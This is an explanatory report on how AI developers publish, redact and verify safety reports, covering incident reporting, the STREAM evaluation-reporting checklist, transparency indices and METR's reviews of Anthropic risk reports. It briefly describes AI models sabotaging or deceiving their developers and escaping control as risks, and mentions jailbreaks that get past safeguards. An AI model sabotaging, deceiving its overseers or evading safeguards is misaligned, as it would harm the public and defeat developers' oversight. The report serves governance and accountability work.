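# Public, anonymised and verifiable safety reporting by AI developers: what the rules require and what other industries show

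## What a safety report is, and what public, anonymised and verifiable mean

An AI safety report is a document in which an AI developer describes the dangers of its models, how it tested for them and the precautions it took. The largest developers began publishing these reports voluntarily. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) made part of this practice a legal duty. Lawmakers said one reason was that some developers' reporting was not consistent or complete enough to protect the public. The law covers frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, and defines them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

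People who debate safety reports usually want them to be public, to protect certain names or details, and to be open to checking. These aims conflict, because removing every name makes a report hard to check, while publishing enough detail to check it may reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse the model.

### Four documents, three audiences

The frontier AI framework is the most general of the documents. It is a developer's published account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk across its models. California law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. A model could do this by, for example, helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Frameworks mostly describe procedure. The *Responsible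 Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has sections on the timing of risk reports, on redactions and on the choice of outside reviewers.

Developers publish a model report when they release a new model. It describes the model's capabilities, the tests run on it and its safeguards. Companies usually call it a system card or model card, while the term in the California statute is "transparency report". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, for instance, covers one model that the company released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. One form, Claude Fable 5.1, is for general use and has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

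A risk report is a developer's overall argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic set out to assess how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given what they can do and what the company has done to contain them. Such a report also includes the company's reasons for continuing development, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

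The fourth document, the incident report, describes one event in which a model caused or nearly caused harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions one such event, in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. In its example of a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, a model produces a political deepfake for a user, and social media platforms take it down before it spreads.

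Neither example would count as a "critical safety incident", the category that developers must report to the state of California. This narrow category requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, except when a model deceives its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act sets a different threshold, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that databases, laws and international bodies differ on whether a near miss is an incident. Developers also disclose incidents in other documents. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed the lapse covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and also refers to an incident whose details Anthropic redacted.

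The public is one of three possible audiences for a safety document. Wei and Heim distinguish disclosure, reporting and sharing, which most writers on AI use as synonyms. Disclosure goes from one party to many, as when a company posts a system card on its website. Reporting goes upward from one party to another, typically from a company to a government agency. Sharing goes in several directions among equals, as when rival developers warn each other about a flaw.

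A company may have to give these audiences different versions of the same facts. In California, the public can read a large developer's framework and transparency reports online. The developer sends summaries of the risk from its internal use of its own models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and these are exempt from public records requests. The statute creates no separate channel for reporting to other developers. Companies have shared information about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centres for years, but it is still unclear how antitrust law would treat competing AI developers that exchange safety information.

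### What anonymisation can hide

An anonymised report may withhold the identity of the person who reports, the company, or the injured or affected party, or it may withhold technical detail. An engineer may fear for her job if she is named, and a business may not want its customers to know that an AI agent broke into its systems. Technical detail may be withheld so that readers can't copy the trick that defeated a safeguard.

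A regulator can hide some identifying details and publish others, so it matters which ones a rule protects. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. The California Legislature did not define "anonymized", so it is unclear whether readers will learn which company had the incident. That detail matters most for accountability. The public loses little when a report withholds the name of an employee who is afraid to be identified, as long as it names the employer.

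Besides what is missing, there is the manner of its removal, and this decides how much an investigator has left to work with.

Nobody but the author knows who wrote an anonymous report. An investigator can look for corroboration but usually cannot ask the author further questions, and Wei and Heim note that anonymous systems can hinder accountability for that reason. Anonymity does not always prevent contact, however. Large developers in California must give their safety staff an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, so they need a way to reply without knowing the person's name.

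The recipient of a confidential report knows who wrote it but keeps the name from everyone else. The recipient can easily follow up with the author, but if the name leaks, others can easily retaliate. People will only use the channel if they trust whoever runs it.

A de-identified report is one from which someone has removed names and identifying details before passing it on, as NASA does with reports from pilots and other aviation workers. Later readers can study the event but cannot question the person who reported it. Wei and Heim put anonymous and de-identified reports in one category, but the distinction is useful because the first recipient of a de-identified report may have known who wrote it and been able to ask questions before the name was removed. De-identification can also fail. Sidhu and colleagues point to research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised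 or aggregated data.

Aggregated information consists of totals or summaries that combine several reports so that no single report is visible. Investigators can use it to spot trends, but it is almost no help in finding the cause of a particular event. Aggregation also needs a large number of reports to work. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, recommends sacrificing detail to make categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. Because there are few frontier developers, if a yearly table showed a single case of a model deceiving its developer, competitors and journalists could narrow the source to a handful of companies.

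Redaction removes a passage from the public version of a document whose full text is kept elsewhere. Of these methods, it hinders an investigator least, because the evidence survives and someone with authority can demand the original. The table of contents of Anthropic's February risk report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]". Developers that redact documents they must publish under California law have to describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

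### What makes a claim verifiable

The idea of judging AI developers by whether outsiders can check their claims goes back at least to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that people can support or challenge with evidence and argument. This is looser than formal verification, which requires a mathematical proof that a technical claim holds. Hardly any claim about the safety of a large model will meet that standard, so in practice verifiability is a matter of degree, which can be divided into four levels.

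A company's claim that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon is too vague to test. A claim that trained biologists got past the model's safeguards in two of 500 attempts meets the lowest level of verifiability, because evidence could prove it wrong.

At the next level, the company would have to describe its method so that others could repeat it, including who the biologists were, what they asked, how long they had and how it scored the answers. The STREAM checklist sets out what a model report should contain for this purpose.

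Readers can repeat a developer's tests from the published text only to a limited extent, because a full list of the questions would help an attacker. The third rung is therefore an outsider who has seen the evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone cannot support well-founded trust in frontier developers, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. An outsider with access can sometimes tell. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. Its reviewers read five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, they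 tried to flag the conclusions that rested on non-public evidence. Developers still grant such access more often as a favour than because outsiders have a right to it. Brundage and colleagues describe private contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and developers with substantial influence over what the outsider may examine and publish.

On the top rung, a false statement carries a penalty. In California, a large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds. How effective the penalty is depends on the lower rungs. A court cannot find a statement false unless it makes a specific enough claim, and the attorney general is unlikely to learn that a specific claim is false unless someone outside the company or a whistleblower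 inside it has seen the evidence.

Companies can mislead the public about harm when nobody outside sees their evidence, as the history of tobacco illustrates. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, recounts how cigarette manufacturers in 1954 paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty while privately funding research that confirmed the harm. Litigation eventually forced the record into the open, and the 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 to $240 billion over its first 25 years, but by then the public had gone decades without the companies' own evidence. Energy companies behaved similarly. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company's public statements treated such projections as speculative. The report concludes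 from these cases that transparency is necessary but insufficient, and that an industry's claims about itself need independent validation.

The analogy is limited because nobody has shown that AI developers are hiding comparable secrets, and several publish results that embarrass them. Some claims also can't be checked, however willing the company is. Brundage and colleagues conceded in 2020 that not all important claims can be verified, and a prediction about what a model will do in untested circumstances is probably one that can't.

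### Learning and accountability

The weak point of incident reporting is getting someone to file a report, because often the only people who know about an incident are the ones with the most to lose from describing it.

Wei and Heim studied existing incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They concluded that designers of any such system must make choices on seven dimensions.

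| Dimension | Choices |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, to prevent the next harm; accountability, to make those responsible for the last one answer for it |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, employees, companies, third parties, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard (a capacity to do harm); situation (a hazard in a setting where it could do harm); near miss; harm event |
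| Enforcement | Voluntary, mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential, anonymous |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing with trusted parties, disclosure to the public or those affected, audit, regulatory action |

Proposals for AI reporting rarely go into this much detail. Wei and Heim coded 30 articles against their own list of seven dimensions, and three covered them all. Twenty-one did not address whether reporters would be anonymous, and 18 did not address whether reporting would be mandatory.

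The goal of a reporting system constrains most of the other design choices. Learning from incidents requires reports of near misses, since these far outnumber disasters. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. But a near miss leaves no victim to complain, so the organiser depends on candour from the people involved, who have good reason to keep quiet if they could be fined or dismissed. Accountability requires names, evidence that can withstand challenge, and the power to punish. Wei and Heim find that systems with both goals are possible in theory but rare in practice, and they suggest that policymakers who want both may have to build separate systems.

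The evidence that fear deters individuals from reporting is fairly strong. Fear of being identified and facing reprisal is among the main reasons people give for not reporting, and it persists even in anonymous systems. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of court proceedings.

Most AI safety reports come from companies, which also cite legal uncertainty and liability as reasons for not reporting. Yet requiring them to report seems to work to some extent. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that making firms report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practice. The study also found that in states that exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when the thieves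 had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

European aviation partly resolves the conflict that Wei and Heim describe. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with compulsory de-identification and a "just culture", a policy of not punishing the person who reports. A duty to report therefore need not threaten the reporter. But this arrangement depends on giving up punishment of the reporter, which the public may not accept when the reporter is also the company that caused the harm.

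There is no agreement on what AI incident reports are for. Sidhu and colleagues list several possible purposes, including providing enough detail to analyse causes, flagging events that deserve investigation, and revealing patterns across many events. Each purpose requires different information and allows for a different amount of secrecy. Whatever the purpose, the same four questions apply to any reporting system, in AI or another industry: whom do the reports name, who sees the full record, who checks it, and what happens if a report is false or missing?

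## Model reports and the STREAM checklist

When developers conclude in a model report that a new model is safe to release, they usually base part of their case on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method of scoring the answers. An outsider can learn little from a score alone. A score of 60% on a set of virology questions could be alarming or unremarkable, depending on how well virologists do on the same questions, how many answers the model had to choose from and whether it refused to answer some questions.

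McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list what a developer should publish alongside such a score. STREAM is short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and cite as a precedent medicine's CONSORT guidelines, which tell researchers what to report about a clinical trial. Version 1 covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, though they think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and other dangers. STREAM is voluntary, unlike the transparency reports that California requires.

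### Twenty-eight criteria in six categories

Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. A developer gets half a point for publishing the minimum, a full point for adding all or most of the rest, and nothing otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues think a model report gives outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests independently only if it gets full marks on every criterion. The information must also be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's designers published human experts' scores in their own paper, a developer that uses the benchmark must repeat those scores, so that readers have all the evidence in one place.

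| Category | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The capability tested and the threat it relates to; the scores that would show the model has or lacks it; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring method; who wrote the answer key and how they checked it. For human graders: who they were, how they graded, how far they agreed. For an automated grader: which model, how it graded, whether anyone compared its grades with another grader's |
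| Model elicitation (3) | The exact version tested; the safeguards in force and any attempts to get round them; the methods used to bring out the model's best performance |
| Model performance (3) | Average or best scores; margins of error and the number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance (5) | If people took the test: who they were, how they scored, under what conditions. If not: why not, and what to compare the model with instead |
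| Results interpretation (5) | The conclusion about risk and the evidence for it; the results that would have overturned it; a forecast of near-term performance; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any notable disagreements |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria. A test normally has either human or automated graders, and it either has a human baseline or lacks one, so at most 23 apply. Fewer apply to a multiple-choice test, which needs no graders.

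A benchmark stands in for something nobody can safely test, such as whether a novice could make a pathogen with the model's help. The criteria on threat relevance let a reader judge how well it does so. The developer has to name the kind of attacker, the kind of weapon and the model capability that would help them. In one of STREAM's invented examples, the attackers are a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. The developer believes laboratory technique is a major barrier for them, so it tests whether the model can troubleshoot experiments.

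The developer also has to state which scores would count as strong evidence. In the example, a score below 60%, the level of undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert ability, because multiple-choice questions are easier than laboratory work. A higher score would be only minor evidence of danger and a reason to test further. Readers also need to know whether the developer set these thresholds before seeing the results, since a developer that set them afterwards could put them just above its model's score.

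Nine criteria cover test design and grading, because a score can be misleading for reasons unrelated to the model. A test with few questions gives a noisy score, and answer keys contain mistakes. Models can guess at multiple-choice questions, while open-ended answers need a grader, who may lack expertise or disagree with other graders. Automated graders have biases, such as giving higher marks to answers from their own model family. Readers can decide how much a gap of a few points matters if they know who the graders were, how often the graders agreed and whether the graders could tell which answers came from a model.

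A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing it out, which researchers call elicitation, can involve better prompts, extra tools, more computing time or a version of the model without the safety training that makes it refuse. In a 2026 assessment, SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, noted that two earlier models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its test sets. Their raw scores would therefore understate what they knew.

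Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, often allowed only one attempt at self-improvement tasks, and used the consensus of 32 answers to each multiple-choice biology question. Each choice may be reasonable, but readers need to know about them to compare the results.

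The performance criteria address the difference between a model's typical and best performance. Publishing the average suits most products, but for dangerous capabilities the best run may matter more, because one correct set of instructions is enough to do harm. In another of STREAM's invented examples, a model averages 47% under standard conditions and 64% when it is given more time and extra software and scored on the best of five attempts.

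Human scores give the reader a familiar baseline for the model, provided that the developer explains who the humans were, because "expert" can mean almost anything. People who were poorly paid, short of time or cut off from the internet will do badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without human scores may compare its model with other models, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each model looks only slightly more capable than the one before, readers may miss that the series has become dangerous.

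The last category covers how the scores led to the decision. A developer has to say which results would have led it to a different conclusion, and whether it recorded this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. Readers can then apply the company's own rule to its results. They also learn how long staff had to consider the results before deployment, which for some past releases was only hours or days. The criterion on disagreement is probably the most uncomfortable for a company. Its sample text describes a safety team in which three of eight core members disputed the official interpretation of the evidence.

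Government bodies give evaluators similar advice in less detail. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommends describing each evaluation separately, including the elicitation used. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* puts a clear statement of an evaluation's purpose first.

### Details too dangerous to print

Under STREAM, a developer can leave details that could help an attacker out of its public model report without losing marks. Examples are a question that describes a step in making a weapon, or a working jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards). The developer must give the details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement about them, known as a third-party attestation, in the report. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report served a similar purpose.

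Redaction is enough for sample questions. One of STREAM's examples is a question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and most of the answer blacked out. Each redaction is labelled with a description, such as "4 redacted protocol steps", and a rough word count. A reader can still see that the test requires a long laboratory procedure rather than recall of a fact, and learn from the accompanying note that the question is about average difficulty for the test.

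Under the rule, developers decide for themselves what is too sensitive to publish. McCaslin and colleagues say little about what the outsider's statement must cover, although for elicitation they do ask for a statement about its rigour. Confirmation that someone at an institute received a file would be much weaker than a judgment that the elicitation was thorough.

Companies may also disagree with STREAM about which information should be public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, sorts information about biological safety tests into three tiers. The public tier includes the models tested, sample tasks and high-level findings. "In-depth evaluation methods" and fully specified threat models are shared only within trusted networks, and specific vulnerabilities stay private. A developer that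 followed these tiers might therefore withhold some of the detail on elicitation that STREAM requires it to publish. It could then earn full marks only if an outsider vouched for the withheld detail.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

The first published test of the STREAM checklist on real documents was *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), which came out two months after the checklist. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti graded the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025. They chose companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks and had published enough to grade.

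For most tests, two analysts separately compared the text with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where possible and otherwise by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered their objections before finalising the grades. Only one analyst reviewed the Gemini report at first, for lack of time, but all three authors discussed it in the meeting.

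Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one test in the three reports. Another eight were partly met at best, and no test met the remaining seven, even partly.

This count is generous because it combines the best passages from three companies. Reporting on individual tests scored much lower. In the o3 report, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological threats. Anthropic's highest-scoring test reached 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's reached 5 of 19.

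The companies had different gaps in their reports, which suggests that many would take little work to fill. All three had used a version of SecureBio's virology test. Google DeepMind gave labelled margins of error for its result but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled margins.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Without human scores, readers could see that it was somewhat better than its predecessors but not whether that was worrying. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from the benchmark papers to the chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the humans took a harder version of the virology test, but it is much more informative than a comparison with earlier models.

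Three of the seven criteria that nobody met are especially important for checking a conclusion. No developer published a sample question from its benchmarks, gave full details of its elicitation or stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. Anthropic, for example, used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Readers could not tell from its description whether the questions tested recall or planning, and they could not check the questions themselves. Anthropic came closer to meeting the third criterion because it published a threshold for each benchmark, but it did not explain how results on several benchmarks would combine to change its conclusion.

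Developers may have good reasons for some of these gaps. Sample questions can leak into later models' training data and spoil a test, and details of elicitation can be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues reply that one partly redacted question carries little risk, and that an outsider can check the elicitation.

All three graders had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently. The developers had written their reports before the checklist existed, so the results measure their reporting habits rather than their compliance. The results probably make the industry as a whole look better than it is, because these reports were among the most detailed available. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven developers from July of that year, records minimal detail and no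 quantitative results for Meta.

### How a virology score hid an improvement

One result in the o3 report shows how much a single criterion can matter. OpenAI used 350 virology questions from SecureBio to test whether its models could troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%. A reader would naturally infer that o3 was no better than o1 at this troubleshooting.

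OpenAI had used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested the models that way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

| Answer format | o1 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% | 0 points |
| Identify all correct answers | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

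Reed and colleagues suggest that models had reached the highest score they were likely to get in the easier format, so greater skill no longer raised their scores, while the harder format could still measure improvement.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* gives this test's format as "single select multiple choice" and reports that every model tested, including the older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. It does not explain how the format affects the scores. One more sentence would have warned readers that picking one correct answer is easier than finding them all, so two models could score the same on this test and still differ in ability. STREAM's criterion on answer format and scoring covers this, since full marks require a developer to flag scoring details that readers would not notice and that could affect the results.

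OpenAI explained such a change well in the next passage. It had turned 108 multiple-choice questions on laboratory protocols into open-ended ones, and it said this made the test harder and more realistic. It also described the 19 scientists with doctorates who supplied the human baseline.

SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have disclosed a departure from it. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so comparing 59% directly with 44% is not reliable. Comparing the two models within each format is more reliable. Two of STREAM's authors work at SecureBio, so they have a stake in its method, but the point about format does not depend on whose test it is.

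The example also does not show that OpenAI reached the wrong verdict. OpenAI judged that o3 fell short of its "High" threshold for biological risk, but said that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon. Readers could not see that trend from the virology result as printed.

### A good account of a bad test

STREAM grades how well a developer reports its evaluations, not how good the evaluations are. A thorough report on an irrelevant test would score higher than a short summary of an excellent one. McCaslin and colleagues state that a developer can meet the standard with highly flawed evaluations, as long as it publishes enough for outsiders to discover the flaws, and that nobody should use the grade to judge whether a model is safe.

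This is a sensible division of labour if someone then reads the details and judges the test. The checklist offers less protection against a developer that conceals information. Several requirements apply only when there is something to disclose, such as an unusual feature of the scoring or a problem with the human participants' behaviour. If a company doesn't disclose it, outsiders often won't be able to tell, and the grade may not suffer. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a reason for more transparency, but a company willing to do that could also fill in a checklist falsely.

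Version 1 also leaves out human uplift studies, which provide some of the strongest evidence. In these studies, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. Developers increasingly rely on them because models now get close to the top score on many benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists them among several kinds of evaluation, including propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

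The 28 criteria do not cover whether people in an uplift study's group without the model used a chatbot at home, or whether the group with the model knew how to get useful answers from it. They also do not cover whether the participants resembled the attackers the company is worried about or were its own employees. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on these points, based on interviews with people who have run such studies.

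### Model reports since STREAM

Nobody appears to have published STREAM grades for the model reports of 2026, and version 1 still seems to be the only version. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time, but their sample was too small and covered too short a period to show this. Passages in several 2026 reports do resemble the reporting described in the checklist.

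OpenAI warned in its *GPT-5.6 August Update* that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones, because the graders, datasets and other details change. This is close to the warning missing from the virology result, but it concerns tests of how models handle harmful requests, not tests of biological skill. It is also less useful than a specific warning, because readers cannot tell from it which changes made a test easier or harder.

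The report on OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* marks statistically significant changes from the previous model with an asterisk and names the statistical test. Without the asterisks, a reader would have worried more about the fall in the hateful content score, from 0.904 to 0.827, than about the smaller fall in the sexual content score, from 0.857 to 0.806, but only the smaller fall was marked as significant.

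Developers also state conclusions about risk near the start of some reports. OpenAI wrote that *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, its model for life-science research, met the company's High threshold for biological and chemical capability but not the Critical one. OpenAI left out results from other fields, saying that the model performs there much like GPT-5.5, on which it is based. If STREAM covered those fields, its single-document rule would count against this omission.

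In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. It also described the model as less capable than its larger models. STREAM allows a developer whose model is not at the frontier to compare it with a stronger one. This comparison is reassuring only if the stronger model was well tested.

A broader measure points to a decline in openness, at least up to the end of 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney share no information about the risks of their models or the steps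 they take to reduce them.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that the index included the same three model families that Reed and colleagues had studied. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Google's by six and Anthropic's by five.

The scores fell partly because the index team added indicators and made several others harder to satisfy, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) page explains. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores also partly reflect effort. Companies that wrote their own submissions scored considerably higher than the six of the 13, including Anthropic, for which the index team had to compile the information.

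Most of the indicators cover matters other than dangerous capabilities, such as training data, energy use and a model's effects on the economy, so IBM's score of 95 does not mean that it documents biological tests better than Anthropic does. Wan and colleagues, much like Reed and colleagues, find that companies publish plenty of evaluation results but too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the results.

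Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests. STREAM has no criterion for this. The omission matters less for tests of danger than for scores used in advertising, because a model that has already seen the answers will look more dangerous than it is.

In the most recent large survey, *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database of more than 100,000 benchmark results of all kinds for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. Where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same thing, outsiders had provided 16.6% of these settings and developers 0.0%. Some of the missing settings may be in documents the database does not capture, and few of the benchmarks concern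 weapons, so the figures are at best a rough guide to safety testing.

Reuel and colleagues also checked how often anyone had repeated a result, and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half the cases.

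## Outside reviewers who see the unredacted report

Outsiders seldom repeat developers' tests, so much of the checking has to start from evidence the developers hold. A developer can show that evidence to an outsider in confidence, and the outsider can tell the public whether it supports the company's conclusion. Under STREAM, developers need such an attestation when they leave dangerous details out of a model report. Anthropic has gone further by showing METR non-public versions of its risk reports, or the evidence behind them. METR published five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, under terms that kept changing.

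### The first review

Anthropic's first risk report, from summer 2025, was about the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) has an appendix on how METR checked that conclusion.

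From 20 August a small METR team had the full report, a copy with the proposed redactions, and a draft critique by a team inside Anthropic. The reviewers also read samples of data from earlier tests and could question staff in a shared chat channel. They asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it knew of nothing else essential to judging the model's dangerous abilities. To check Anthropic's answers, METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen them. It had done only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

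In one answer, Anthropic initially said there had been negligible training pressure of a kind that can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had to take other claims on trust, including Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into successive models, which it could not directly verify.

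Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred in the text. METR confirmed this, which gave readers some assurance that nothing was missing elsewhere. The redactions covered technical details of training, differences between models and the state of internal research. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions' scope, the reasons given for them, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they hid anything material to a disagreement. METR could therefore call a redaction unjustified, as long as it did not reveal the contents.

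It found the redactions justified on balance. But its agreement with Anthropic was based partly on withheld facts about how much the models differed in capability, so it asked the company to summarise those facts. Anthropic added some of this information to the final version.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. Some of these were new, so Anthropic had resolved more than 11 of the original 23. METR agreed that the risk was low but still thought Anthropic was overconfident about how reliably its tests and monitoring would reveal a problem. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement, and changed nothing.

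### Private answers and a miscounted survey

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR spent about a month on its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and published it on 12 March in two versions, one on the report as METR first received it and one on Anthropic's revision. Readers could compare the two and see that the revision had resolved two significant issues and six minor ones.

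The public report had five redactions, each explained in a footnote. Four footnotes cited intellectual property and one cited public safety. METR noted that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive, and that the safety footnote should also have mentioned operational security. It thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. Overall, it judged that publishing the redacted passages would have harmed the company without much improving the public's understanding of the risk.

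Some of what METR learned was not even in the unredacted report. Anthropic answered METR's questions privately, and METR dropped or softened several objections as a result. For example, METR learned that an automated check had failed to run on 4% of the model's training environments, and that a basic human review had found those no more worrying than the rest. Anthropic also disclosed that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated what the model could do. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments had undiscovered flaws.

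METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published these answers. Readers can see from a footnote that a passage is missing, but they cannot tell when a fact was never included. A reviewer who judges only the marked redactions will miss these omissions, which are the larger category of withheld evidence.

The third review was the most critical. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, and so posed very little risk from automated research. This section of the report had no marked redactions, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, especially a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out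 that the lowest available answer was a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would therefore have given the same answer.

Five of the 16 participants had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR wrote in the original version of its review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It removed this point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the mistake. Readers could learn about the five initial answers from the model's system card, but only someone with access to Anthropic could have learned that one response was missing.

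METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to show this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. If METR had seen only the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

Anthropic could have vetoed both spring reviews but did not. The only change it obtained was in the first, where METR reworded one minor point about training. Even an unused veto can distort the public record, since readers can't tell how a reviewer might have written without it. But METR had permission to say publicly that a review was under way, so a missing review would have been conspicuous.

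### More access, more redactions

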